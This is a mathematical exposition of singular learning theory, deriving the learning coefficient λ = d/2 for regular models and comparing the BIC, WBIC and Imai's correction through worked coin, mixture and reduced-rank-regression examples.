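The learning coefficient of a regular model depends only on its number of parameters, d. Watanabe proves in Lemma 3 of the 2012 paper that λ = d/2 and m = 1 if the true distribution is regular for the model, w0 lies in the interior of the parameter set, and the prior density is positive at w0. The proof uses resolution of singularities, but we can derive the result more simply from the volume of an ellipsoid.

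### The volume of an ellipsoid

K is zero at w0 and positive everywhere else, so its Taylor expansion around w0 has no constant term and no linear term. It starts with

K(w) ≈ ½ (w − w0)ᵀ J (w − w0),

where J is the Hessian at w0. The right-hand side is at most ε inside an ellipsoid centred on w0. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue j, the ellipsoid reaches out to a distance of √(2ε/j). Its volume is the product of these d distances times the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1). (The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k.) The product of the eigenvalues is det J, and the prior density hardly varies over such a small region, so

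v(ε) ≈ φ(w0) (2πε)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) √det J).

The volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), with no logarithmic factor, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Each of the d directions contributes a factor of √ε, which adds ½ to the exponent. Dividing the tolerance ε by 100 divides the volume by 10 when d = 1 and by ten billion when d = 10.

The first of two gaps in this argument is that K is only approximately quadratic. But in a small enough neighbourhood of w0, K lies between 0.99 and 1.01 times the quadratic form, or between any other pair of multiples on either side of 1, so the true region lies between two ellipsoids of nearly equal volume. This step works only if J is positive definite. If an eigenvalue were zero, the ellipsoid would be infinitely long in that direction, and the higher terms of the expansion would determine the volume.

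Second, K can't be arbitrarily small far from w0, because w0 is the only minimiser and the parameter set is closed and bounded. Outside any neighbourhood of w0, K stays above some positive number, so once ε is below that number, every parameter with K less than ε lies in the neighbourhood.

For the fair coin with a uniform prior, K(w) = −½ log(4w(1 − w)). This is at most ε on an interval of length √(1 − e^(−2ε)), which is the exact volume. The ellipsoid formula, with d = 1 and J = 4, approximates it as √(2ε). At ε = 0.01, the exact volume is 0.1407 and the approximation is 0.1414.

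### Watanabe's proof

Watanabe shifts the parameters so that w0 = 0 and writes K exactly as ½ wᵀ J(w*) w, where J(w*) is the Hessian of K at some point w* between 0 and w. Because J(0) is positive definite, the eigenvalues of J(w*) stay above some positive number ℓ as long as w is close enough to 0.

The next step is a change of variables known as a blow-up, with one chart for each of the d parameters. In chart i,

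w_i = u_i, and w_j = u_i u_j for every other j.

The coordinate u_i measures how far out a point is, and the other coordinates are slopes, w_j/w_i, which give its direction. Every term of the quadratic form multiplies two components of w together, and every component has a factor u_i. Hence

K = u_i² · ½ ûᵀ J(w*) û,

where û is the vector with 1 in position i and the slopes in the other positions. Because of that 1, the length of û is at least 1, so the factor multiplying u_i² is at least ℓ/2 and never vanishes. K is now a power of one coordinate times a positive factor, as Hironaka's theorem promises.

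The Jacobian is |u_i|^(d−1), because a small change in any of the d − 1 slopes moves w by |u_i| times as much. In the notation of the previous section, the coordinate u_i has 2k = 2 and h = d − 1, so its ratio (h + 1)/(2k) is d/2. The slopes have k = 0, so they don't affect λ. All d charts give the same ratio, and only u_i attains it in each chart, so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

In two dimensions, with parameters a and b, let J have diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entries q. Then K is ½(pa² + 2qab + rb²) plus higher-order terms, and the two charts are as follows.

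| Chart | a, b | K to leading order | Jacobian (up to sign) | (h + 1)/(2k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁, u₁u₂ | u₁² · ½(p + 2qu₂ + ru₂²) | u₁ | u₁: 1 |
| 2 | u₁u₂, u₂ | u₂² · ½(pu₁² + 2qu₁ + r) | u₂ | u₂: 1 |

The quadratic in the first bracket has no real root if q² < pr, that is, if det J is positive. Since p is also positive, the bracket is positive for every slope u₂. The same argument shows that the second bracket is positive. So λ = 1 = d/2 and m = 1. Two charts are necessary because the first leaves out the points with a = 0 and b ≠ 0, where the slope b/a would be infinite.

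Take K = a² + b², Watanabe's own illustration of these two charts, with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1. The prior density is ¼. Chart 1 with slopes between −1 and 1 covers the part of the square where |b| ≤ |a|, and chart 2 covers the rest. They contribute equally to the zeta function, so

ζ(z) = ½ ∫∫ |u₁|^(2z+1) (1 + u₂²)^z du₁ du₂ = (1/(2(z + 1))) ∫ (1 + u₂²)^z du₂,

with both variables running from −1 to 1. The pole is at z = −1, as it should be. At that point the remaining integral is π/2, so near the pole ζ(z) is about (π/4)/(z + 1). The number π/4, called the residue, is also in the volume: K ≤ ε describes a disc of area πε, which is a fraction πε/4 of the square.

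A single blow-up is enough only because J is positive definite. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, works through a case where it isn't. Someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The three parameters are the biases of the two coins and the probability of picking the first. If the reports look like those from a fair coin, then after a change of variables K behaves like a² + b⁴ near the point where both coins are fair, and the third parameter affects only the coefficients. In chart 2, a² + b⁴ becomes u₂²(u₁² + u₂²). The bracket is zero at u₁ = u₂ = 0, so Kurumadani has to blow up that point again. This gives a ratio of 3/4, half the 3/2 that a regular model with three parameters would have.

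Graziani and Lin derive d/2 in other ways. Graziani uses polar coordinates, in which K is a multiple of ρ² and the volume element contains ρ^(d−1). The zeta function then has the factor ∫ ρ^(2z+d−1) dρ, which has a simple pole at z = −d/2. The blow-up is an algebraic version of this, with slopes instead of angles. Lin first changes variables to turn K into w_1² + … + w_d² plus higher-order terms, then plots the exponents of each term as a point in d-dimensional space. Each squared term gives a point at distance 2 along its axis. The flat face through these points meets the diagonal, where all coordinates equal some t, at t = 2/d, and λ = 1/t = d/2. Lin presents the result as showing that the BIC is a special case of Watanabe's formula.

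### The penalty and its constant

With λ = d/2 and m = 1, the coefficient m − 1 of the log log n term is zero, and the free energy theorem becomes

F_n = nL_n(w0) + (d/2) log n + O_p(1).

The second term is Schwarz's penalty. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) cite Lemma 3 for this step in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, a study of a method for fine-tuning large neural networks. They describe the result as recovering "the classical BIC asymptotics."

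The theorem puts everything else into a bounded term, whereas the Laplace approximation gives the constant explicitly. But the reasoning behind the theorem also yields the constant if we carry it one order further. As before, ignore sampling noise at first and consider Z(n), the average of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. We can group the parameters by their value of K. Let v′(t), the derivative of the volume function, be the density of prior volume at K = t. Then

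Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nt) v′(t) dt.

Lin points out that this makes Z(n) the Laplace transform of v′, while the zeta function is its Mellin transform, a similar integral with a power of t in place of the exponential. This is why the poles of one function determine how fast the other shrinks. For a regular model, differentiating the ellipsoid formula gives

v′(t) ≈ φ(w0) (2π)^(d/2) t^(d/2−1) / (Γ(d/2) √det J).

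The integral of e^(−nt) t^(d/2−1) from zero to infinity is Γ(d/2) n^(−d/2). The two gamma functions cancel, which leaves

Z(n) ≈ φ(w0) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det J.

This is the Gaussian integral from the Laplace approximation, with the factor 2π, the determinant and the prior density. So besides λ, the volume method recovers every term that does not vanish as n grows, including those Schwarz dropped.

The zeta function contains the same information. By Lin's general formula for the coefficients, a simple pole at −λ with residue R contributes R Γ(λ) n^(−λ) to Z(n). In the two-parameter example, R is π/4 and λ is 1, so Z(n) ≈ π/(4n). The prior density is ¼ and √det J is 2, so the Laplace expression is ¼ · (2π/n) / 2, which is also π/(4n).

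For the coin, v′(t) is close to 1/√(2t) for small t, and the integral is √(π/(2n)), or 0.1253 at n = 100. Its negative logarithm is 2.077. In a sample with exactly 50 heads, L_n and L are the same function, so there is no sampling noise to ignore. Adding the fit term of 69.315 therefore gives 71.392, the Laplace value in the table of coin tosses.

### From w0 to the maximum likelihood estimate

The remaining difference from the BIC is that the fit term is nL_n(w0) instead of nL_n(ŵ). For a regular model, we can calculate this difference by including the sampling noise we had left out.

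Measure parameters on the scale at which n observations can distinguish them, x = √n (w − w0). The gradient of L_n at w0 is zero on average, but in any one sample it is off by about 1/√n. Let ξ be −√n times this gradient, which is approximately normal with mean zero when n is large. To second order,

n(L_n(w) − L_n(w0)) ≈ ½ xᵀJx − ξᵀx.

So the noise adds a linear term to the bowl, which moves the bottom from x = 0 to x = J⁻¹ξ and lowers it by ½ ξᵀJ⁻¹ξ. The new bottom is at the maximum likelihood estimate, and therefore

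n(L_n(w0) − L_n(ŵ)) ≈ ½ ξᵀJ⁻¹ξ.

The right-hand side converges in distribution as n grows, so the difference is O_p(1), and replacing w0 with ŵ changes only the bounded term. If the model is also realizable, J equals the Fisher information, which is the covariance matrix of ξ. Then, for large n, ξᵀJ⁻¹ξ is distributed approximately as a sum of squares of d independent standard normal variables. Its mean is d, so the mean difference tends to d/2. Watanabe states this value without proof.

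In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 5. The difference between the maximum log-likelihood and the log-likelihood at the true parameter is 0.50 for a sample with 55 heads and 2.01 for one with 60. The average difference over all samples is close to ½.

Without realizability the difference is still bounded, but its mean can differ from d/2. If the model is a normal distribution with mean w and variance 1, and the data have variance s², then ŵ is the sample mean and the difference is n(ŵ − w0)²/2. Its mean is s²/2, so data with variance 3 would give 1.5 instead of 0.5.

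The same calculation finishes the free energy. Integrating over the shifted bowl gives the Gaussian integral from before, multiplied by exp(½ ξᵀJ⁻¹ξ) because the bottom is lower. The extra factor is exactly what turns nL_n(w0) into nL_n(ŵ):

F_n = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det J − log φ(w0) + o_p(1).

This is the Laplace approximation, except that the Hessian and the prior are evaluated at their limiting values. To prove a different theorem in the 2012 paper, Watanabe computes nearly the same integral around ŵ, including the constant, but with the likelihood raised to the power 1/log n.

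When the fit term is evaluated at w0, the bounded term in the theorem stays random even for very large n, because it contains −½ ξᵀJ⁻¹ξ. When the fit term is evaluated at ŵ instead, the bounded term converges to a constant. In singular models the two fit terms can differ by much more than d/2, which is why Watanabe warns against swapping one for the other in that case.

### Several separate optima

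Lemma 3 assumes a single best parameter, but several isolated ones, such as the relabelled copies in the mixture of two normal distributions, do no harm. Suppose there are N best parameters, all in the interior of the parameter set, each with a positive definite Hessian and a positive prior density. For small ε, the parameters with K ≤ ε form N separate ellipsoids, and their volumes add:

v(ε) ≈ (C₁ + … + C_N) ε^(d/2).

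Each constant depends on the prior density and the Hessian at its own optimum. The exponent is still d/2 and there is no logarithmic factor, so the multiplicity m is still 1, however many optima there are. In the zeta function, N simple poles at the same point add up to one simple pole with a larger residue. Kurumadani's definition reflects this by taking the largest multiplicity at any one optimum instead of the sum.

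Z(n) is also a sum of N terms. If the optima are relabelled copies of one another, their Hessians have the same determinant. If the prior density is also the same at each copy, the terms are equal, and the free energy is log N lower than it would be with one peak alone. If the densities differ, the reduction is smaller. For example, a second copy with a third of the prior density of the first lowers the free energy by log(4/3), or 0.29, instead of log 2, or 0.69.

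We can check this with the coin again. Let the chance of heads be w², with w uniform between −1 and 1. A fair coin then has two best parameters, w = 1/√2 and w = −1/√2, and J is 8 at both. For 50 heads in 100 tosses, the formula gives −log Z = 2.423 when both peaks are included. The exact value is 2.427, and either peak alone would give 3.120.

The argument depends on all the best parameters describing the same distribution, which Watanabe assumes throughout the 2012 paper. A misspecified model could have two best parameters that describe different distributions, each equally far from the true distribution. By chance, one of them would usually fit the sample better, and the difference in nL_n would be of order √n. One peak would then be so much larger that the other would add almost nothing to the total.

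Graziani extends the result to networks whose activation functions are powers. In these networks, scaling up a unit's input weights and scaling down its output weights can leave the function unchanged, so the best parameters are not isolated points. Let d now be the number of parameters minus the number of independent rescalings. If K curves upward in all d remaining directions at every best parameter, then λ is d/2 and m is 1, even when several separate families of parameters compute the same function. In one of Graziani's examples, d is 8 and there are three such families, and the learning coefficient is 4, the same as it would be with one family.

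Although log N doesn't grow with n, it can be large. Consider a network with one input, one output and a hidden layer of 1,000 tanh units. Reordering the units leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights and the bias of any one unit. Each solution therefore has 2^1000 · 1000! copies, a number whose logarithm is about 6,600. If these copies were the only optima and each was nondegenerate, the BIC penalty for the network's 3,000 parameters would be about 20,700 at a million data points.

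However, the copies don't make the network simpler in any useful sense. Suppose an analyst keeps only one ordering of the units and one choice of signs, and rescales the prior so that it still integrates to 1. The prior density at the remaining optimum rises by a factor of N. This lowers the free energy by log N, which cancels the increase from removing the other copies, so the marginal likelihood doesn't change.

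## What is recovered exactly, what up to a bounded error, and what not at all

A general theory can recover an older result exactly, asymptotically or only structurally. In an exact recovery, the old result follows as an identity that doesn't involve the sample size. In an asymptotic recovery, the two results agree up to an error we can bound for large n. In a structural recovery, the general theory keeps only the form of the old result.

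The values λ = d/2 and m = 1 for regular models are exact. They depend on K and the prior, neither of which involves a sample, and they don't require the model to contain the true distribution. For example, if we fit a normal distribution with unknown mean w and variance 1 to data whose variance is 3, K is still ½(w − w0)² because the variance of the data cancels out, so λ is still ½.

The theory recovers Schwarz's penalty, but the BIC matches the free energy only up to a bounded error. This error does not vanish as n grows, because it comes from the constant terms that Schwarz dropped.

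### One temperature instead of many

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy even when λ is unknown. It is the average of nL_n(w) over a flattened version of the posterior, with density proportional to exp(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w), where the inverse temperature β is 1/log n. Setting β to 1 instead would give the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 would give the prior. With 100 data points, β is 0.217, so each observation has about a fifth of its usual weight.

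To see how one such average can stand in for the free energy, Watanabe considers

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−βnL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The free energy at inverse temperature β is 0 at β = 0, because the prior integrates to 1, and it is the ordinary free energy F_n at β = 1. Its slope at any β is the average of nL_n over the tempered posterior at that β, so F_n is the mean slope between β = 0 and β = 1. Statisticians use this to compute free energies by simulation, but they have to simulate at many temperatures and combine the results.

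The mean value theorem reduces the many temperatures to one. At some β* between 0 and 1, the slope of the free energy equals its mean over that interval, so the average of nL_n at β* is exactly F_n. There is only one such β*, because the slope always falls as β rises (its derivative is minus the variance of nL_n). *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) points out that the density at β* is equally far from the prior and the posterior in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

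We usually can't calculate β* directly because it depends on the data, the model and the prior, but for large n it is close to 1/log n in every model. We can see why by ignoring sampling noise and the log log term. The density of prior volume at K = t is proportional to t^(λ−1), and weighting it by exp(−βnt) gives a gamma distribution, under which nt has mean λ/β. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) calls this a thermal correction. For the average of nL_n to match the free energy, λ/β must equal λ log n. The λ cancels, leaving β = 1/log n.

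Watanabe proves only that β* log n tends to 1 as n grows, where β* is the inverse temperature at which the average equals the free energy. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) overstates this by describing the two as equal at exactly 1/log n. After 50 heads in 100 tosses of the coin with a uniform prior, β* is 0.225, while 1/log n is 0.217. In a regression on 42 pine specimens, Friel and colleagues found that β* was about 0.19, while 1/log n was 0.267.

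### Closer to the BIC than to the free energy

Watanabe's Theorem 5 concerns regular cases, including those where the model doesn't contain the true distribution:

WBIC = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + o_p(1).

The difference between WBIC and the BIC vanishes as n grows. The proof applies the Laplace approximation to the flattened posterior, which is nearly normal around ŵ with inverse covariance βnJ. Under this distribution, the quadratic part of nL_n has mean d/(2β), which equals (d/2) log n because β = 1/log n. The prior density and the determinant of J cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the average.

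Those are the terms that separate the BIC from the free energy. WBIC lacks them too, and in a regular model it therefore ends up closer to the BIC than either is to the free energy. For the coin with a uniform prior and half the tosses heads, we can calculate WBIC exactly:

| Tosses | WBIC | WBIC minus BIC | WBIC minus exact free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.781 | −0.302 | −0.146 |
| 100 | 71.468 | −0.150 | 0.069 |
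| 1,000 | 696.566 | −0.035 | 0.190 |
| 10,000 | 6,936.071 | −0.006 | 0.219 |

At 100 tosses, WBIC happens to be closer to the free energy than to the BIC. With more data, it becomes a worse estimate of the free energy because it converges to the BIC, whose error tends to 0.226.

The size and sign of the error depend on the prior. One of Friel and colleagues' test cases is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, where the prior for the mean is itself normal with mean μ and variance v. From their exact formulas, the free energy minus WBIC tends to

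½ log v + (w0 − μ)²/(2v).

When the prior is centred on the truth, the gap is 1.15 for a prior variance of v = 10 and 3.45 for v = 1,000. It is zero for v = 1 and negative for v < 1. If v = 1 but the prior's centre is off by 1, the gap is ½.

Friel and colleagues found that WBIC was too low under one prior and too high under another in the pine regression, although 42 specimens are too few for the limit to be reliable. Under a vague prior, the exact free energy of one model was 310.13 and WBIC averaged 308.34. Under a much tighter prior, the exact value was 327.23 and WBIC averaged 331.04. With 532 records from a diabetes study and a vague prior, WBIC was about 5.8 too low for a logistic regression with five coefficients. Part of the error cancelled when they compared this model with one that had an extra coefficient. WBIC gave a Bayes factor of 9.3, against a benchmark of 14.0, and took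 about a tenth of the computing time of the many-temperature method.

### Imai's correction

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified a bias in WBIC that doesn't depend on regularity. On the scale used here, where a low value favours the model, the result is

E[WBIC] = E[nL_n(w0)] + λ log n − ν + o(1).

The last quantity, ν, is the singular fluctuation. Its estimate is β/2 times the sum, over all data points, of the variance of each point's log-probability over the flattened posterior. Since ν is positive, WBIC is on average lower than the two leading terms of the free energy. Imai proposed adding the estimate of ν to WBIC.

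In a regular model this bias is already implicit in Theorem 5. WBIC converges to the BIC, which has nL_n(ŵ) in place of nL_n(w0), and the previous section gave d/2 as the average difference between these two terms when the model contains the truth. According to Watanabe's 2024 review, ν is also d/2 in this case. In Imai's worked example, a normal mean, the difference stays random however large n is, but its average is ½. One line of the example has the difference converging to ½ in each sample, which is incorrect, but the result requires only the average.

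Imai tested the correction on the same pine data and on the mixture of two normal distributions. For the mixture, the data came from a single standard normal, so λ is ¾. Imai averaged the mixture values over 1,000 simulations and estimated the free energy from ten million draws from the prior.

| Test | Free energy | WBIC | WBIC plus estimated ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, density (n = 42) | 310.13 | 308.09 | 310.10 |
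| Pine, adjusted density (n = 42) | 301.70 | 299.33 | 300.83 |
| Mixture, n = 50 | 74.32 | 73.36 | 73.90 |
| Mixture, n = 200 | 288.84 | 287.81 | 288.40 |

The correction helped in all four cases, but it does not always bring WBIC closer to the free energy. It removes the bias relative to nL_n(w0) + λ log n but leaves out the constants that depend on the prior. All four tests used fairly vague priors, under which WBIC was too low before the correction. For the fair coin with a uniform prior, WBIC is already too high, and adding ν increases the error from 0.22 to 0.72 at 10,000 tosses.

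Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, obtained the same term when they related WBIC to WAIC, Watanabe's criterion for predictive accuracy. But both derivations rely on an expansion for a fixed temperature, and WBIC's temperature changes with n. This matters when the multiplicity m is greater than 1. For K = a²b², where m = 2, the average of nK at β = 1/log n is, without sampling noise,

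½ log n − log n / (log(n/log n) + 1.96).

The fraction tends to 1, so WBIC is lower by a further constant that Imai's formula omits. Imai's tests couldn't have revealed the omission because m is 1 in all of them.

For singular models, WBIC also has errors that grow with n. It omits the free energy's term −(m − 1) log log n, and it can have a random error of order √(log n), which averages to zero over samples. The random error arises when sampling noise in nL_n doesn't cancel in the average over the flattened posterior. In a normal model with mean w and true mean 0, the noise changes nL_n by opposite amounts at w and −w, so it cancels. If the model's mean is w² instead, the noise has the same sign at both points and doesn't cancel. Watanabe proves that it always cancels in the regular case of Lemma 3, but it need not cancel in the three-parameter network with λ = ¾. For that network, the standard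 deviation of the error at a million data points could be as high as 2.3, compared with a penalty of 10.4. Both errors grow more slowly than log n, so WBIC still has the right leading terms.

### Why the fit term can't use the maximum likelihood estimate

In a singular model, the difference nL_n(w0) − nL_n(ŵ) is usually much larger than d/2, its average in a regular model. Watanabe's explanation is that the difference behaves like the maximum of a Gaussian process, or the largest of infinitely many correlated normal variables.

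Suppose we fit a wave, a cos(bx), to data that are pure noise with variance 1, with x spread evenly between 0 and π. The true height a is 0, so the frequency b has no effect and every b is optimal. At any one frequency, fitting the height to the sample improves the log-likelihood by ½ on average. But ŵ also has the frequency that best fits the sample. If b can be anything from 1 to 1,000, the whole-number frequencies alone give 1,000 uncorrelated waves, and the best of them improves the log-likelihood by about 6.

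K is a² times a factor that depends on b but stays away from zero, so λ = ½. At a million data points, the penalty ½ log n is 6.9, and replacing nL_n(w0) with nL_n(ŵ) would cancel most of it.

The difference is still bounded as n grows, provided the parameter set is closed and bounded, so Drton and Plummer's criterion for singular models can use ŵ and still have the correct log n term, as Watanabe notes in the 2024 review. WBIC avoids the problem by averaging over parameters instead of picking the best one.

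The wave also shows the limits of treating 2λ as an effective number of parameters. In a regular model that contains the truth, d/2 is the coefficient of log n, the value of ν and the average amount by which ŵ overfits. In singular models these three quantities can differ. The wave has one effective parameter judged by its penalty, but a regular model would need twelve parameters for its ŵ to overfit by 6, as the wave's does. *Differentiable Causal Discovery* describes λ as taking the place of the nominal dimension, which is right for the penalty but not for ν or the amount of overfitting.

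Only the BIC's form, a fit term plus a multiple of log n, carries over to singular models. Anyone can compute the BIC from a fitted model and a parameter count, but λ, which replaces half the parameter count as the coefficient of log n, depends on the unknown true distribution and on the prior.

### When λ and d/2 part company, and when they don't

Regularity implies λ = d/2, and the converse nearly holds if the optimal parameters are in the interior and the prior is positive there. A degenerate Hessian would then put λ below d/2, so if λ = d/2, every optimum is isolated and nondegenerate.

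The converse fails if the prior can be zero at the optimum. One example is a normal distribution with mean w³ and variance 1, when the true mean is 0. Then K = w⁶/2, whose second derivative vanishes at w = 0, so the case is singular. Under a uniform prior, λ is 1/6. If the prior density is instead proportional to w², then h = 2 and 2k = 6 in the ratio (h + 1)/(2k), so λ = 3/6 = ½, the same as d/2. The two agree because a prior proportional to w² is a uniform prior on the mean u = w³, so the marginal likelihood is identical to that of the ordinary regular model with mean u.

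A prior that vanishes at a regular optimum w0 raises λ above d/2. If its density vanishes like the h-th power of the distance from w0, the prior volume within a distance r of w0 shrinks like r^(d+h), so λ is (d + h)/2. Theorem 5 then fails as well, because its proof divides by the prior density at ŵ.

A boundary changes λ only if K rises from it with a nonzero slope. In one dimension, K is then proportional to the distance from the boundary instead of its square, and λ is 1. In d dimensions, if the optimum lies on one such smooth boundary and K curves upward in the other d − 1 directions, then λ = 1 + (d − 1)/2. If K has zero slope at the boundary and a positive definite Hessian, the boundary only removes part of the ellipsoid, and λ remains d/2.

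The coins from earlier sections include examples of a vanishing prior, a sloping boundary and a redundant parameter. We can calculate WBIC for each of them after 100 tosses:

| Coin | d/2 | λ | Exact free energy | WBIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, uniform prior | ½ | ½ | 71.399 | 71.468 | 71.617 |
| Fair, prior zero at w = ½ | ½ | 3/2 | 74.935 | 75.514 | 71.617 |
| Two-headed | ½ | 1 | 4.615 | 4.402 | 2.303 |
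| Fair, two redundant parameters | 1 | ½ | 70.788 | 71.068 | 73.920 |

WBIC is within 0.6 of the exact free energy for all four coins, while the BIC is off by more than 2 for the last three. So WBIC stays close to the free energy even when λ is above d/2, a case people tend to overlook because discussions of singular models concentrate on values below d/2.

In the example with mean w³, the prior proportional to w² is Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. Jeffreys' prior gives a set of distributions the same probability however we parametrise them. Its density is zero wherever the Fisher information is degenerate, and Watanabe reports that under this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models.

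Under Jeffreys' prior, the learning coefficient λ can be strictly greater than half the parameter count. Suppose each observation is a pair of independent normal measurements with variance 1 and means a and a²b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1 and both true means are 0. Then K = ½(a² + a⁴b²), and the optimal parameters form the line a = 0. Half the parameter count is 1. A uniform prior gives λ = ½, while Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to a², gives λ = 3/2. The penalty for the same set of distributions is therefore half the BIC's under the uniform prior and one and a half times the BIC's under Jeffreys' prior.

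Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior when some finite model contains the truth and the aim is to identify that model, because the small penalties of singular models make it harder to rule out models that are too large. He considers this prior inappropriate when no finite model contains the truth.

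## What agreement with the BIC can and cannot test

In physics, a new theory usually has to reproduce the old one wherever the old one worked. Niels Bohr applied this requirement to quantum theory and called it the correspondence principle. Relativity meets it too, since Einstein's formula for kinetic energy reduces to Newton's ½mv² at low speeds. The reduction to the BIC suggests a similar argument for singular learning theory. Watanabe's formula gives the right penalty for regular models, where statisticians already knew the answer, so perhaps we should trust it for singular ones.

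How strongly agreement with the BIC supports singular learning theory depends on what other theories would also reproduce the BIC. In physics, Einstein's formula for kinetic energy reduces to Newton's ½mv² at low speeds, but so does ½mv²(1 + v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives 1.29mc² and the other gives 0.73mc², and only experiments with fast particles could show which is right.

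Watanabe's formula is a theorem rather than a law of physics, so if its proof is sound, it holds for every model that meets its conditions. Agreement with the BIC then follows from the formula and adds no evidence that it is true. Disagreement would have revealed a mistake in one of the two derivations, more likely Watanabe's, because a proof by resolution of singularities is much harder to check than the Laplace approximation.

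The reduction is therefore mostly useful for catching errors in definitions and calculations. For example, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues write the resolved divergence as a product of powers u^k and take the smallest (h + 1)/k, while Watanabe writes u^(2k) and takes the smallest (h + 1)/(2k). Putting Watanabe's k into the other formula doubles λ. In a regular model the mistake is obvious because λ comes out as d instead of d/2. Drton and Plummer mention a published formula for the multiplicity in normal mixtures that doesn't apply when the model has exactly as many components as the true distribution, where the multiplicity is 1, as agreement with the BIC requires.

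### Rival penalties

Agreement with the BIC rules out a penalty such as d log n or (d/4) log n, but it gives no reason to prefer λ to other coefficients of log n that have the same value in regular models. Examples are half the raw parameter count, half the identifiable dimension (the number of parameters the model would need if it had no redundant ones), and half the rank of the Hessian at an optimal parameter. In a regular model, all of these equal d/2, because no parameter is redundant and the Hessian, a positive definite d × d matrix, has rank d.

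Singular models do separate them. The raw parameter count already gives the wrong λ for the coin with two redundant parameters. For the three-parameter network, λ is ¾, but half the identifiable dimension is 1, and the Hessian's rank also gives the wrong value. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues calculate λ for networks whose layers all reuse the same two weights, and find that it can fall as the network gets deeper, although half the parameter count stays at 1.

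### Reduced rank regression

These examples are calculations, but Watanabe also estimated λ from simulated data for a model called reduced rank regression. The model multiplies M inputs by an H × M matrix A and then by an N × H matrix B to predict N outputs. It is a neural network with H hidden units and no activation function, so the product BA has rank at most H. The model has H(M + N) parameters, but replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹, for any invertible H × H matrix G, leaves BA unchanged. This makes H² of the parameters redundant, so the identifiable dimension is H(M + N − H).

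Watanabe used six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3. He generated 100 datasets of 500 observations each and fitted every rank from 1 to 6. To leading order, the average of nL_n(w) over the posterior at inverse temperature β is nL_n(w0) + λ/β. Watanabe computed this average at β = 1/log n and at β = 1.5/log n, then divided the difference between the two averages by the difference in 1/β. This estimates λ without knowledge of the true distribution. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe had already derived the theoretical values of λ in 2005.

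| Fitted rank | Half the raw count | Half the identifiable dimension | Theoretical λ | m | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

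The raw count is wrong at every rank. Up to rank 3, the identifiable dimension and the theory give the same prediction, because the only degeneracy comes from the redundant parameters. The two predictions differ only when the fitted rank exceeds the true rank, and in that case the averages are much closer to the theory's.

The averages fall short of the theoretical values at ranks 4 to 6. With 100 datasets, the standard error of each average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the shortfalls of 0.31, 0.26 and 0.47 are four or five standard errors. Watanabe attributes them to terms that grow more slowly than log n. Going by the leading terms, the log log n term should lower the estimate by about 0.25 at this sample size when m is 2. This would account for most of the gap at rank 4 and about half of it at rank 6. It can't explain the gap at rank 5, where m is 1, so other finite-sample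 effects or imperfect sampling must also contribute. A single dataset would have done little to distinguish the rival predictions at rank 4, which differ by 1, because the standard deviation is 0.60.

WBIC chose the true rank, 3, in all 100 datasets, but this is weak evidence for the theory. On average, WBIC was 3,018 higher at rank 2 than at rank 3, so a criterion with any sensible penalty would have rejected rank 2. WBIC was also higher at ranks 4, 5 and 6, by 6.8, 12.2 and 16.6, but the BIC would have rejected these ranks too. For large samples, going from rank 3 to rank 6 improves the maximum log-likelihood by only 4.5 on average, which is half the number of additional identifiable parameters. The BIC's penalty would rise by 28 using the identifiable dimension and by 112 using the raw parameter count.

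Likewise, the proof that Drton and Plummer's criterion for singular models is consistent would still work with other numbers in place of the learning coefficients, provided they were in the right order. Choosing the right model is therefore a much weaker test than predicting the free energy.

The Hessian's rank gives a different result in this experiment because it varies among the optimal parameters. If A has rank a and B has rank b, the Hessian's rank is 6a + 6b − ab, the number of independent directions in which the product BA can move to first order. When the fitted rank is 6, half the Hessian's rank is 13.5 at optimal parameters where A and B both have rank 3, and 18 where one has rank 6 and the other rank 3. The correct value, 17, lies between the two, and the rule doesn't determine which optimum to use.

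### Naive Bayes networks

The identifiable dimension can be the wrong one to use in the BIC even when it equals the number of parameters. Rusakov and Geiger (2005), in *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks*, studied a model that explains several yes-or-no features by an unobserved class, within which the features are independent. For example, the features might be symptoms and the class an undiagnosed disease. With two classes and f features, the model has 2f + 1 parameters, made up of f probabilities for each class and one parameter for the relative size of the classes. If f is at least 3, all of these parameters are identifiable for a typical true distribution.

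Rusakov and Geiger found that the coefficient of log n depends on how many features are actually related to the class:

| True distribution | Coefficient of log n | With ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the model | (2f + 1)/2 | 10.5 |
| Only two features depend on the class | (2f − 1)/2 | 9.5 |
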